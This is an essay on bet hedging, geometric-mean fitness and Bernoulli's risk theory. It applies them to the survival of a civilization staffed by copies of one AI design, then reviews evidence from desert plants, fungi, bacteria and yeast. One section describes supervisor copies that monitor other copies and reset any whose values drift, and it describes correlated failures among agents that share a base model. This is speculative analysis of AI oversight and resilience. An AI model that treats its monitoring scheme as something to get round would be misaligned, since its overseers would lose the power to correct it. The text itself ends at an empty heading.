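# Bet hedging, requisite variety and the survival of a uniform AI civilization

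## Long-run survival and the question about uniform AI civilizations

Bet hedging is a strategy, best known from evolutionary biology, that gives up some average yield for steadier results across generations. A plant that produces some seeds suited to dry years and some suited to wet ones falls behind its neighbours in a run of wet years, but its line survives a drought. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued for a related principle in cybernetics, the study of control and regulation, in the 1950s: a system can keep its essential conditions steady only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances it meets. Both ideas bear on how well a civilization run by copies of a single artificial mind would survive, a possibility that writers on artificial intelligence have begun to discuss.

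### Genotype, phenotype and standing diversity

An organism's genotype is the set of inherited instructions it carries. Its phenotype is the form and behaviour that result. Organisms with the same genotype can have different phenotypes because they grew up in different conditions or because chance affected their development.

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, use an imaginary annual plant that lives where each year is either wet or dry. One genotype always grows into a form that does well in drought, and another into a form that does well in rain. Each seed of a third, mixed genotype becomes the drought form with probability 0.44 and the rain form otherwise, whatever the weather. Two sister plants of the mixed genotype may therefore perform quite differently in the same year, but they pass on the same instructions, and the seeds of a drought-form mother can grow into either form.

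The unit to track over many generations is the genotype, counted across all its carriers. An annual plant experiences only one year's weather, but its lineage has to survive every kind of weather that comes. Starrfelt and Kokko point out that a genotype that does best in wet years but always dies out in a drought cannot prevail in the long run.

Standing diversity means the differences that already exist among living individuals before a shock arrives. A field with both forms of the plant has it, but a field of only rain-form plants does not, even if a botanist has stored drought-resistant seed. When some of the plants already have the right form, nobody has to notice the drought or work out a response. The differences must also affect whether the plants survive the shock, so variation in flower colour alone would not help in a drought.

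### Why growth multiplies

A population's growth compounds. The biologist Stephen Stearns (2000) explains in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)* that if a genotype leaves twice the average number of offspring in one generation and three times the average in the next, its success over the two is six times the average, not five. A population's final size is its starting size multiplied by each year's growth factor, so a single factor of zero makes it zero. Even a lineage that has grown tenfold every year for a hundred years cannot recover if it loses every member in the next.

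Growth factors well above zero can also do great damage. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Strategy A multiplies the population by 2 in a good year and by 0.3 in a bad one. Strategy B multiplies it by 1.2 in a good year and leaves it unchanged in a bad one.

| | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Size after 10 good and 10 bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 2 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.775 | 0.006 of the start |
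| Strategy B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.095 | 6.2 times the start |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the factors divided by how many there are. A is the better strategy by that measure. But one good year and one bad year multiply A's population by 2 × 0.3, or 0.6, so ten of each, in any order, reduce a population of a million to about six thousand. Over the same years, B's population grows by a fifth for each such pair and ends about six times as large as it began.

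The geometric mean gives the right ranking here. For *n* yearly factors it is the *n*th root of their product:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

It is the constant yearly factor that would have led to the same final size. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle, and the average logarithm of the yearly factors is the long-run growth rate:

r = (ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln xₙ) / n = ln G

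A's long-run growth rate is (0.693 − 1.204) / 2, or about −0.26 a year, and B's is (0.182 + 0) / 2, or about +0.09. A population with a negative rate shrinks in the long run, however high its arithmetic mean. If there is any chance of a growth factor of zero, the rate is minus infinity, because the logarithm of a number goes to minus infinity as the number approaches zero.

A's higher average is still real, but it comes from rare runs of luck. Over twenty years with independent, even odds, A's expected size is 1.15²⁰, or about 16 times the start, against less than 7 times for B. In the best case, twenty good years in a row, A grows more than a millionfold. That outcome has a chance of about one in a million, yet it contributes 1 to the expected multiple of 16. A needs at least thirteen good years out of twenty to avoid shrinking, which happens about 13% of the time, and at least fifteen to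 finish ahead of B, which happens about 2% of the time. Somebody who could spread a stake over thousands of separate worlds and pool the results would be right to choose A, but a lineage or a civilization has only one history.

Smaller swings have the same effect to a lesser degree. Stearns compares a lineage whose factors alternate between 2 and 3 with one whose factors alternate between 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, but after six generations the steadier lineage has left 216 descendants and the other 64. A common approximation puts the geometric mean at μ − σ²/2μ, where μ is the arithmetic mean and σ² is the variance, which measures how widely the factors spread around that mean. For a given arithmetic mean, then, higher variance lowers long-run growth. The formula gives 2.45 and 2.05 for the two lineages, close to the true values of 2.449 and 2.0, but it is unreliable for catastrophic swings.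 A strategy that multiplies by 2.3 in good years and by 0 in bad ones has the same arithmetic mean as A, and the formula gives it a geometric mean of about 0.58, although the true value is zero.

The long-run rate can also be a poor guide to shorter periods. Stearns relays the economist Paul Samuelson's caution that where yields vary little and very bad years are far apart, a risk-prone strategy may outcompete a careful one for hundreds or even thousands of generations. A long stretch of success is therefore weak evidence that a strategy can survive a kind of year it has not yet faced.

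The idea is older than its use in biology. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, proposed valuing a gamble by the geometric mean of the fortunes it might leave behind. Stearns could find no earlier use of this measure. Suppose two players own 100 ducats each and stake 50 on an even chance. Each will end with 50 or 150, which has a geometric mean of just under 87, so by this measure both are worse off for playing, even though the game is fair. Bernoulli added that a man who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", however large the possible gain.

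Bernoulli based the rule on an assumption about value, not on growth over time. He assumed that the value of a small gain to a person is inversely proportional to what that person already owns, and the logarithm follows from that. Biologists reach the same formula without assuming anything about what anyone values, because populations multiply from one generation to the next.

Bernoulli also concluded that merchants should divide goods at risk among several ships. In his example, a merchant called Sempronius has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, and one ship in ten is lost at sea. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to Sempronius if he sends them in one ship and 7,033 if he splits them between two, and their value approaches 7,200 as he adds more ships. The calculation assumes that ships are lost independently. If one storm would sink both ships or neither, the value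 with two ships stays at 6,751.

### A civilization of copies

An institution staffed by software could copy its workers, which no human society has been able to do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, programs that reproduce the working of a particular human brain. An organization could save one emulation in a known and trusted state, copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before its views had time to drift. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that a company could copy its best engineer or manager with skills and judgment intact, and that a single mind could shape far more of the company than in any large firm today. The essay is openly speculative and puts the chance that it is roughly right at 25%. *AGI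 and Lock-in* (2023) argues that institutions staffed by AI could hold to fixed goals for millions of years, though it claims only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

Together, these proposals describe what may be called a uniform AI civilization. One mind design, or a very small number of them, does the work of government, industry, research and defence. Its copies run in many places, so that no earthquake or fire can destroy them all, and error-correcting codes keep the stored original intact. Older copies periodically return to a tested state. Supervisors, themselves copies, watch for departures from the original values and reset or replace any copy that has changed in a way the institution did not intend. Such a civilization might be enormous and very capable. It would have a lot of redundancy but, by its own choice, little standing diversity.

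Copies in a uniform AI civilization can still act differently. They can hold different jobs, learn different facts and receive different instructions, much as plants of one genotype can take different forms. The stored design corresponds roughly to the genotype, and the conduct of a running copy to the phenotype. The analogy is loose, because an institution can inspect and rewrite its designs while a plant cannot, and because there may be no rival civilizations for selection to act on. The arithmetic of multiplication applies despite these differences, because it covers anything that must get through a long series of years, starting each year with what the previous one left.

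This sort of sameness already exists on a small scale. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, describes a model's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because many users send it similar messages, and warns that errors can compound or repeat across conversations. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) raises the same concern about teams of AI agents that share a base model. A single unfamiliar input can make all of them fail at once, and people may then mistake their agreement for reliability. At the scale of whole societies, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes civilization's resilience to its many peoples and institutions, which tend to fail for unrelated reasons. All three works concern whether failures share a cause, as when the ships in the shipping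 example sail through the same storm.

A civilization that makes itself uniform may lower its chance of survival, and even a small difference in yearly risk could matter a great deal over time. In an invented example where the odds never change, a diverse civilization has a 1-in-20,000 chance of complete collapse each year and a uniform one has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Over a century, their chances of survival would be nearly the same, at 99.5% and 99.0%. Over ten thousand years, they would be 61% and 37%. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a civilization would have to keep its yearly risk below about seven in ten million.

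Uniformity might also add little to the risk of total failure, or even reduce it, because it could remove some dangers while adding others. Shulman suggests that copies with matching and stable values could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or police a treaty between states that distrust each other. An estimate of uniformity's net effect on the risk of total failure has to account for the wars and breakdowns it prevents.

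The other question is whether planned reserves could restore what a civilization loses by being uniform. Such reserves may consist of stocks, spare copies, stored designs for other kinds of mind, or the capacity to design new ones in an emergency. Bernoulli gives a simple example of how a reserve can replace other protection. Caius, a merchant in Petersburg, expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles in a season when five ships in a hundred sink, and insurance costs 800 rubles. By the geometric-mean rule, he should buy the insurance if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles and carry the risk himself if it is above. But the calculation assumes that the rest of his money is safe whatever happens to the ship, and that Caius will be there to spend it. A civilization of copies would have to secure both conditions for itself, against shocks that might reach the reserve and its keepers along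 with everything else.

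## Bet hedging: one lineage that produces several kinds of offspring

Unlike Bernoulli's merchant, who could pay an insurer to carry a risk, a plant lineage can protect itself only by giving up offspring. In the strict sense, a strategy is bet hedging if it has a lower arithmetic mean fitness than a rival strategy but a higher geometric mean fitness, because its fitness varies less from one generation to the next. Fitness here is the number of surviving offspring per individual, averaged over everyone who carries the genotype in that generation. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) makes explicit that a genotype hedges only relative to some competitor that does better on average and worse in the long run.

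Dan Cohen modelled bet hedging before it had that name. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), he considered an annual plant whose seeds either germinate or lie dormant, and calculated the fraction that should germinate for the fastest long-run growth. According to Philippi and Seger (1989), in *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited*, the name came from Montgomery Slatkin's 1974 commentary on a model by John Gillespie, titled "Hedging one's evolutionary bets". Slatkin concluded that when two alleles (versions of a gene) give the same average number of offspring, the one with the smaller variance would spread. In 1987, Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann added the requirement that individuals give up some expected fitness to reduce its variance. *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered* (Yasui, 2022) presents their definition alongside Slatkin's.

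### Safe, mixed and coin-flipping strategies

The example of a plant that lives through wet and dry years also comes from Seger and Brockmann. Starrfelt and Kokko give the fitness of four genotypes when wet and dry years are equally likely. The scale is relative (1 might stand for 100 seeds), so a value below 1 does not mean the population is shrinking.

| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
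|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.000 | 0.580 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed (44% dry form, 56% wet form) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest average of the four but still outgrows both specialists. It uses conservative bet hedging, in which every plant has the same safe form that never does very well or very badly. The mixed genotype, which uses diversifying bet hedging, does better still. Each of its plants is a specialist, and in any year roughly half of them have the wrong form. If the generalist, the mixed genotype and the wet-year specialist start in equal numbers, after a century split evenly between wet and dry years the generalist will outnumber the specialist by nearly 4 to 1, and the mixed genotype will outnumber the specialist by 14 to 1.

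The two forms of hedging reduce variation in different ways. Starrfelt and Kokko add a factor, ρ, to the usual approximation for the geometric mean:

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/2μ

As before, μ is the arithmetic mean, but σ² is now the variance in a single individual's success, and ρ is the correlation in success between two carriers of the genotype in the same year. If ρ is 1, all carriers do well or badly together. Conservative bet hedging lowers σ² (to zero for the generalist), while diversifying bet hedging lowers ρ. The success of a plant with the mixed genotype varies slightly more than that of a wet-year specialist (a variance of 0.042 against 0.040), but the correlation between plants drops from 1 to about 0.01, so the genotype as a whole has almost the same success every year.

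A lineage can combine conservative and diversifying bet hedging. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, show how this could work for a trait such as a bird's breeding date, where breeding somewhat late slightly reduces reproductive success but breeding too early can mean losing the whole brood. A genotype can hedge conservatively by moving its average date later, and diversify by scattering dates around that average. In their model, the more the genotype scatters its dates, the smaller the extra shift that conservative hedging adds.

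Neither form is always better. A generalist with a fitness of 0.80 in both kinds of year would beat the mixed genotype in the table, so which is better depends partly on how much fitness a plant loses by being able to cope with both. It also depends on how much the weather varies. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, 2008) finds that diversification is advantageous only within a certain range of environmental variation, and that a generalist does better in environments more predictable than those in that range.

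*Bet-hedging as an evolutionary game* (Olofsson, Ripa and Jonzén, 2009) lists a further form, adaptive coin flipping, in which an individual chooses one strategy at random with fixed odds. A diversifying mother puts both kinds of offspring into one clutch, while a coin-flipping mother might lay only large eggs this season, and the lineage is mixed because other mothers choose differently by chance. In a large population the result is much the same, but in a small one chance can leave only one kind. If five mothers each chose between the wet and dry forms at the odds in the table, all five would choose the same form about 7% of the time. The boundary between diversifying and coin flipping is not sharp, since Starrfelt and Kokko describe the mixed genotype itself as flipping a biased coin for each seed.

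### Cohen's seed model

In Cohen's model the two phenotypes are a seedling and a dormant seed. The simplest version has three quantities. Each year a fraction *g* of the lineage's seeds germinates. The year is good with probability *p*, and then each seedling leaves *Y* seeds. In a bad year every seedling dies without leaving any. Dormant seeds all survive until the next year, and no seed has any clue to what the year will bring. For each seed in the soil at the start, the number a year later is

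good year: 1 − g + gY

bad year: 1 − g

With each kind of year weighted by how often it occurs, the long-run growth rate is

r(g) = p ln(1 − g + gY) + (1 − p) ln(1 − g)

At the best value of *g*, a small increase in germination adds exactly as much to the first term as it takes from the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(Y − 1) / (1 − g + gY) = (1 − p) / (1 − g)

Multiplying out, most of the terms cancel and leave g(Y − 1) = pY − 1, so

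g = (pY − 1) / (Y − 1)

The formula applies when *pY*, the average yield of a seedling, is greater than 1. Otherwise a seed does at least as well by staying in the soil, and the best fraction is zero.

Suppose four years in five are good and a seedling leaves ten seeds in a good year, so *p* = 0.8 and *Y* = 10. The best fraction of seeds to germinate is 7/9, or about 0.78.

| Fraction germinating | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
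|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 5.5 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.78 | 8.0 | 0.22 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 9.55 | 0.05 | 7.65 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

At the best germination fraction, the population grows about 3.9-fold a year in the long run. Full germination has the highest average growth, 8-fold a year, but the population dies out in the first bad year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and its chance of lasting twenty is about 1%. Compared with full germination, the best strategy gives up a fifth of the yield in good years and about a fifth of the average. Moderate errors in the fraction reduce long-run growth fairly little. A lineage that germinates half its seeds, or 95% of them, still grows more than threefold a year. Growth drops steeply as the fraction gets close to 100%.

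The size of the harvest has little effect on the best fraction of seeds to germinate. If good years yielded 100 seeds per plant instead of ten, that fraction would rise only from 0.78 to 0.80. When the yield is large, the best fraction is roughly the probability of a good year, as Rees (1994) notes in describing Cohen's result. Even a very large harvest therefore doesn't justify germinating every seed if a bad year could kill all the seedlings.

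Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, use a version in which only a fraction *s* of dormant seeds survives each year. The best fraction to germinate is then (pY − s)/(Y − s). If half the dormant seeds died each year in the example above, it would rise slightly, to 0.79, because waiting would be riskier. They applied the formula to rainfall records from 12 places in Arizona and California where the plant *Plantago insularis* grows. A winter counted as good if one month had more than 17 mm of rain, which they judged enough for germination, and the next two months had more than 24 mm and 30 mm. They left out winters too dry for any seed to germinate, and assumed that each plant produced 100 seeds in a good winter and that no dormant seeds died. The best fraction was 0.78 at Florence, Arizona, the wettest site, and 0.10 at Sentinel, where only 11% of the winters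 with enough rain to start growth had enough to finish it.

### Shared risks and independent ones

The advantage of leaving some seeds dormant depends on the assumption that a bad year kills every seedling. Suppose instead that each seedling still had a 0.2 probability of failing, but independently of the others. Of a million seedlings, between 799,000 and 801,000 would nearly always succeed. The lineage would then multiply by almost exactly 8 every year, with almost no risk of being wiped out, and full germination would be the best strategy.

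Whether risks are independent or shared affects the geometric mean through ρ. Starrfelt and Kokko show that when risks are independent, ρ falls to one divided by the number of carriers. In a large population this is close to zero, which leaves little variation for hedging to remove. They illustrate this with a mother who lays two eggs where each nest has an even chance of flooding. If she puts both in one nest, she is equally likely to have no surviving offspring or two. If she uses two nests, she has one half the time, and none or two a quarter of the time each. The average is one in both cases. Using two nests gives her line little advantage in a large population, because other mothers' luck makes up for any one mother's loss. By their formula for independent risks, the advantage in a population of 1,000 is only 0.0005 of an offspring, so almost any reduction in offspring from the effort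 of building a second nest would cancel it. If one flood would drown every nest in the valley, two nests would be no safer than one. The lineage would need eggs that can survive under water, or some mothers that lay in another season.

Shpak and Proulx (2007) point out that chance differences between individuals matter less as the population grows. Variation in the environment affects every carrier of a genotype in the same way, so its effect is as strong in a population of a billion as in one of a hundred. A large population therefore protects a lineage well against independent accidents but hardly at all against shared ones.

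When risks are only partly shared, even a little independence can make extinction much less likely. Yasui simulated a genotype without hedging whose offspring numbers had a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10, with negative draws counted as zero. About 6.5% of draws were zero. If the whole lineage depends on one draw per generation, it has about an even chance of dying out within ten generations. When the lineage lived in two patches with independent conditions, 90 of 2,000 simulated lineages died out in that time. With five patches, all five would have to fail in the same generation, which has a chance of about one in a million.

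Ecologists call this the grain of the environment. It is coarse if all members of a generation meet the same conditions and fine if conditions differ from place to place within the reach of a lineage. Most real environments fall somewhere between. Starrfelt and Kokko work through a version of the plant example in which a quarter of the ground is dry in mostly wet years and three quarters is dry in mostly dry years. The correlation between specialists drops from 1 to 0.25, and the best share of dry-form plants falls from 0.44 to about 0.30. The lineage can lean more towards the wet-year specialist, which has the higher average, because the variation across the ground already spreads some of the risk.

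Sending offspring far away can be a form of bet hedging, if some die on the journey but the rest end up in places where conditions differ. A lineage that disperses widely has less need for dormancy or mixed forms, and one that uses dormancy or mixed forms has less need to disperse. But dispersal only helps against events that affect a smaller area than the lineage can reach.

### Programmed, inherited and newly arising variation

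A single genotype produces both forms in the mixed strategy. A field could look the same if 44% of its plants carried the dry-year specialist's genotype and 56% carried the wet-year specialist's. Biologists call this genetic polymorphism, and *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* points out that it is hard to tell from bet hedging in practice.

The two fields would differ after a run of wet years. In each wet year, the dry-year specialist leaves only 58% as many offspring as its neighbour, so after ten in a row its share of the field falls from 44% to about 0.3%. If the eleventh year is dry, that field has hardly any suitable plants left. The mixed genotype still produces 44% dry-form plants in the eleventh year, because its wet-form plants carry the instructions for both forms. A long calm period can therefore reduce inherited diversity but not programmed diversity, which each generation produces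 anew.

The standard of proof for bet hedging is therefore strict. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* lists criteria on which researchers broadly agree. Among other things, experimenters must use genetically identical lines and show that cells can switch between the forms in both directions. If a hardy cell's descendants are all hardy, the cell is probably a mutant.

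Mutation, which changes the instructions themselves, can replace hedging when conditions change slowly enough for a lineage to adapt to each change before the next one arrives. *Stochasticity in the Genotype-Phenotype Map* describes bet hedging as advantageous only when conditions change too fast for mutation to keep up, but slowly enough that some form can survive and reproduce.

The three kinds of variation differ most when a lineage meets something entirely new. Selection shaped the forms a hedging genotype can produce, and the share of each, under the conditions its ancestors lived through. A plant that produces one form suited to wet conditions and another suited to dry conditions has none suited to frost. An existing form may still protect the lineage by luck, as dormant seeds would if a new disease attacked only seedlings. But if the disease also rots seeds in the soil, the seed bank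 gives no protection, and Cohen's formula does not allow for that case.

Inherited differences give a population more chances for this kind of luck. A population with many genotypes carries traits that are currently of little use or slightly harmful, and one of them may protect against the new condition. This protection is not guaranteed, because selection did not keep those traits for that purpose and may already have removed the one that would have helped.

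Only new mutation, which needs survivors and time, can supply a response that no living member of the lineage has. Suppose one birth in a million carries a helpful mutation, and a new shock halves a population of 10,000 in every generation. Only about 10,000 more births will occur before the population dies out, so the chance of rescue is about 1%. Hedging can improve those odds by keeping some individuals alive for longer. In populations of genetically identical cells, a few may by chance be in a state that a drug does not affect. *Stochasticity in the Genotype-Phenotype Map* describes the suggestion that such cells give resistance mutations time to arise. This delay is limited because the cells revert to the sensitive state and then probably die if the drug is still present.

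### The dispute over the definition

Philippi and Seger define bet hedging as a trade-off between the mean and the variance of fitness, and most later work has kept the requirement that mean fitness falls. This requirement separates hedging from behaviour that improves an individual's average fitness. A small bird in winter needs enough fat to last a cold night, but extra weight makes it easier for predators to catch. When temperatures vary, carrying some spare fat improves the bird's own average fitness. Haaland and colleagues call this insurance. Under the standard definition, the bird would be bet hedging only if it carried more fat than is best on average.

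Starrfelt and Kokko make the same objection to a field study of frogs. Females that mated with several males and spawned in different nests had more offspring on average, so the habit would spread even if variance had no effect. According to *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, biologists often invoke diversified bet hedging to explain any variation in a trait, without checking whether the variation makes the genotype's success steadier or lowers its average.

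Yasui thinks the requirement is too strict to be useful in experiments, and gives an example with two genotypes. Over three generations, A has a mean fitness of 10, 15 and 1, and B has 9, 9 and 7. B has the lower arithmetic mean (8.3 against 8.7) and the higher geometric mean (8.3 against 5.3), so it qualifies as a hedger. If B's last figure were 9 instead of 7, its arithmetic mean would be 9, higher than A's, and it would no longer qualify, although its fitness would be steadier. Yasui also ran simulations of ten generations each, in which hedging carried a built-in penalty, and found no settings in which hedgers won more than half the contests while also showing the lower arithmetic mean. Yasui proposes counting as bet hedging any strategy that raises the geometric mean across generations and so helps a genotype avoid extinction, whether or not anyone can observe a penalty.

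The simulations are better evidence about experiments than about the concept of bet hedging. The model included a loss of average fitness by design, and ten generations were often too few to reveal it. A defender of the orthodox definition can accept this, because the definition concerns expected fitness, which a short run of data measures badly. Yasui even says that the orthodox definition is reasonable and that biologists have misapplied it. Under the broader definition, almost any improvement in survival counts as bet hedging, because it raises the geometric mean. Yasui embraces that consequence and calls bet hedging a universal law of biology, but a term that broad no longer identifies the cases in which a lineage gives up average yield for safety.

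Each definition also relies on a measure that can mislead. The orthodox one centres on variance, but lower variance does not always mean faster long-run growth. *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) shows that the rule can fail when outcomes are positively skewed, meaning that the unusual years are unusually good. Suppose one genotype multiplies by 0.9 in nine years out of ten and by 1.9 in the tenth, while another multiplies by 1.08 in nine and by 0.28 in the tenth. Both have an arithmetic mean of 1. The first has the higher variance (0.090 against 0.058) but also the higher geometric mean (0.97 against 0.94), because the second genotype's rare disaster reduces long-run growth by more than its contribution to the variance suggests.

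Yasui's definition links the geometric mean to avoiding extinction, but that link is weak in small populations. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* states this objection in its title. For example, suppose ten individuals have a strategy that multiplies their number each year by 200 or by 0.01, with equal chances. Its geometric mean is 1.41, well above that of a strategy that multiplies by 1.1 every year, but a bad first year would probably leave nobody alive. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) raises a related doubt, arguing that the highest average growth rate may not be enough to predict which strategy wins in a finite population.

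*The foundations of bet hedging* (2024), published in *Biology and Philosophy*, finds problems with both the orthodox definition and Yasui's, and proposes a richer classification of how lineages respond to unpredictable variation. The orthodox definition is useful for working out what a lineage gives up for safety, because it includes that loss in the meaning of bet hedging. Meeting the definition also requires strong evidence. In a 2011 review of 103 studies, which Yasui cites, Andrew Simons found strong evidence of bet hedging, based on geometric mean fitness, in only 12.

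## Evidence for bet hedging in plants, fungi and microbes

Seeds that germinate in different years and cells that grow at different speeds are easy to find, but on their own they are weak evidence of bet hedging. The differences could be inherited, responses to cues, or accidents of development that selection never favoured. To prove bet hedging, researchers have to show that a single genotype produces the variation, that the environment changes in ways its carriers cannot predict, and that the variation lowers yield in ordinary times but raises growth over the long run.

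### Standards of evidence

Simons's 2011 review, *Modes of response to environmental change and the elusive empirical evidence for bet hedging*, used six categories of evidence. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, a study of fruit flies, lists them from weakest to strongest:

1. a description of a trait that might be a hedge
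2. measurements of how the relevant part of the environment varies
3. signs that the variability differs between genotypes, or a genetic mechanism that produces it
4. differences in fitness between the phenotypes
5. experiments in which hedging gives a higher geometric mean fitness in a fluctuating environment
6. a match between the observed amount of hedging and the amount that theory predicts.

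The fly study provides evidence in the first three categories. Flies differ in how strongly light attracts them, and strains from Finland and Kenya still differ in how much this preference varies when bred in the laboratory. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya. The experimenters did not establish that a fly's preference affects its survival or reproduction, so the variation could still be harmless noise.

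Yasui counts 12 studies with strong evidence in Simons's review, but Levy, Ziv and Siegal report in *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* that only four cases met the review's most stringent criteria. One of the agreed requirements they list is hard to meet in field studies. The disadvantages of sensing and responding to the environmental shifts must outweigh the benefits. Otherwise plasticity would be the better strategy, and the variation would need another explanation.

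Biologists disagree about some further requirements. Some expect a hedging genotype to have two distinct states, while others accept a continuous range. Many assume that individuals must switch at random, but Levy and colleagues argue that a regular process such as ageing could also produce the variation, provided it runs independently of the environment. The hardest dispute is over origins, because a range of phenotypes may protect a population even if selection favoured it for some other reason or not at all. To rule this out, researchers have to measure fitness while the strategy is evolving, and very few have done so. Levy and colleagues reserve the term "adaptive bet hedging" for the cases where they have.

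Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, called firm experimental evidence of bet hedging "remarkably scant". More candidates have appeared since. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga*, found that genetically identical cells of *Haematococcus pluvialis* split reversibly into mobile and non-mobile types. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* reports a negative result in its title for annual killifishes, which look like good candidates because they live in unpredictable pools.

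### Desert annuals

The longest field record comes from winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert near Tucson, Arizona, where Lawrence Venable and colleagues have followed germination, survival and seed production since the early 1980s. Venable's *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals* (2007) compared species using 22 years of these data. Species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year kept more of their seeds dormant, as expected if delayed germination is a hedge.

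Gremer and Venable (2014), in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants*, estimated how long-run growth in each of 12 species would change with the fraction of seeds that germinated. They then compared the fraction that gave the highest growth with the one they had observed. Delayed germination met the criteria for bet hedging in all 12 species, but the predicted fractions were close to the observed ones only when the models included competition. Cohen's original model leaves competition out, so each seedling's yield in a good year is the same however many others come up. In a real desert, seedlings crowd each other in good years, so a seed that waits gives up less than Cohen's model implies.

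This is evidence of the sixth kind, from the plants' natural environment. Its weakness is that nobody controlled the weather. Species that differ in dormancy also differ in seed size, growth rate and water use, and part of the delay in germination may serve to reduce competition between siblings. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the frequency of bad years.

### A fungus under five frequencies of bad years

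*Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa* (Graham, Smith and Simons, 2014) describes an experiment on a bread mould. Some of the mould's sexual spores (ascospores) germinate promptly and others stay dormant, much like the seeds in Cohen's model. The experimenters let the dormant fraction evolve under five regimes that differed in how often an unpredictable "bad year" occurred, using 12 genetic lineages and 88 independently evolving samples.

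If selection maximized the arithmetic mean, dormancy should have fallen to zero in any regime where fewer than half the years were bad. If it maximized the geometric mean instead, dormancy should have risen in proportion to the frequency of bad years, because in Cohen's formula the best dormant fraction is the probability of a bad year multiplied by *Y*/(*Y* − 1), where *Y* is the yield in a good year.

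The final dormant fractions were proportional to the frequency of bad years. They rose in samples that started with too little dormancy and fell in samples that started with too much. This is hard to explain as a side effect of life in the laboratory, which would probably have pushed all the samples the same way. Graham and colleagues describe the work as the first direct test of the geometric-mean principle.

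The fungus could already hedge through spore dormancy when the experiment began, and the result shows that selection adjusted how many spores lay dormant. The bad years also came at a fixed frequency within each regime, so the lineages could adapt to stable odds.

### Persister cells and slow-growing yeast

A lethal dose of the antibiotic ampicillin quickly kills most cells in a population of genetically identical *E. coli*. A few slow-growing cells, called persisters, die much more slowly. If the drug disappears before they die, they can switch back to fast growth and restore the population. Persisters are not resistant mutants, and most of their descendants are as vulnerable to the drug as the cells that died.

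A small share of persisters can save a population from extinction while barely slowing its growth. Suppose one cell in 100,000 is a persister that hardly divides, and a dose of antibiotic kills all the others. In ordinary times, the persisters reduce the population's growth by about a thousandth of a percent. If the population had a billion cells, 10,000 would survive the dose, and they would need about 17 doublings to bring it back to a billion.

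Experiments and models together provide evidence that persistence is an adaptation. Rainey and colleagues find the case compelling because the best rate of switching depends on how often the environment changes, as one would expect of a strategy tuned to encounters with danger. The mechanism has been harder to establish because persisters are so rare that researchers struggle to identify and study them before the antibiotic has killed the other cells.

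Levy and colleagues got around this problem in baker's yeast by photographing about 100,000 tiny colonies every hour as each grew from a single cell. Although the yeast had plenty of food and no stress, between 1.3% and 10% of the colonies, depending on the strain, grew at less than half the median rate. The team checked several mundane explanations. Crowding by neighbouring colonies and the loss of working mitochondria, which is common in yeast, made almost no difference. Harmful mutations were far too rare to account for so many slow colonies, and slow cells could return to fast growth.

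Slow-growing cells tended to have high levels of Tsl1, a protein involved in making the sugar trehalose. Slow growth and high Tsl1 both predicted which cells would survive heat. The effect was graded, with no sharp divide between vulnerable and protected cells. Cells with a lot of Tsl1 also tended to be older, meaning they had divided more times.

Genes affect how wide the range of growth rates is. Deleting either of two genes, *HTZ1* or *BEM1*, more than quadrupled the share of slow colonies, while deleting *SWA2* or *NOT5* cut it by more than half. Selection could therefore widen or narrow the range, but the experiment does not show that it ever did. Levy and colleagues mention that old cells might survive heat as a by-product of making more protective proteins to deal with accumulated damage. They call their finding bet hedging but leave open whether it is adaptive.

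### Random switching that evolved in the laboratory

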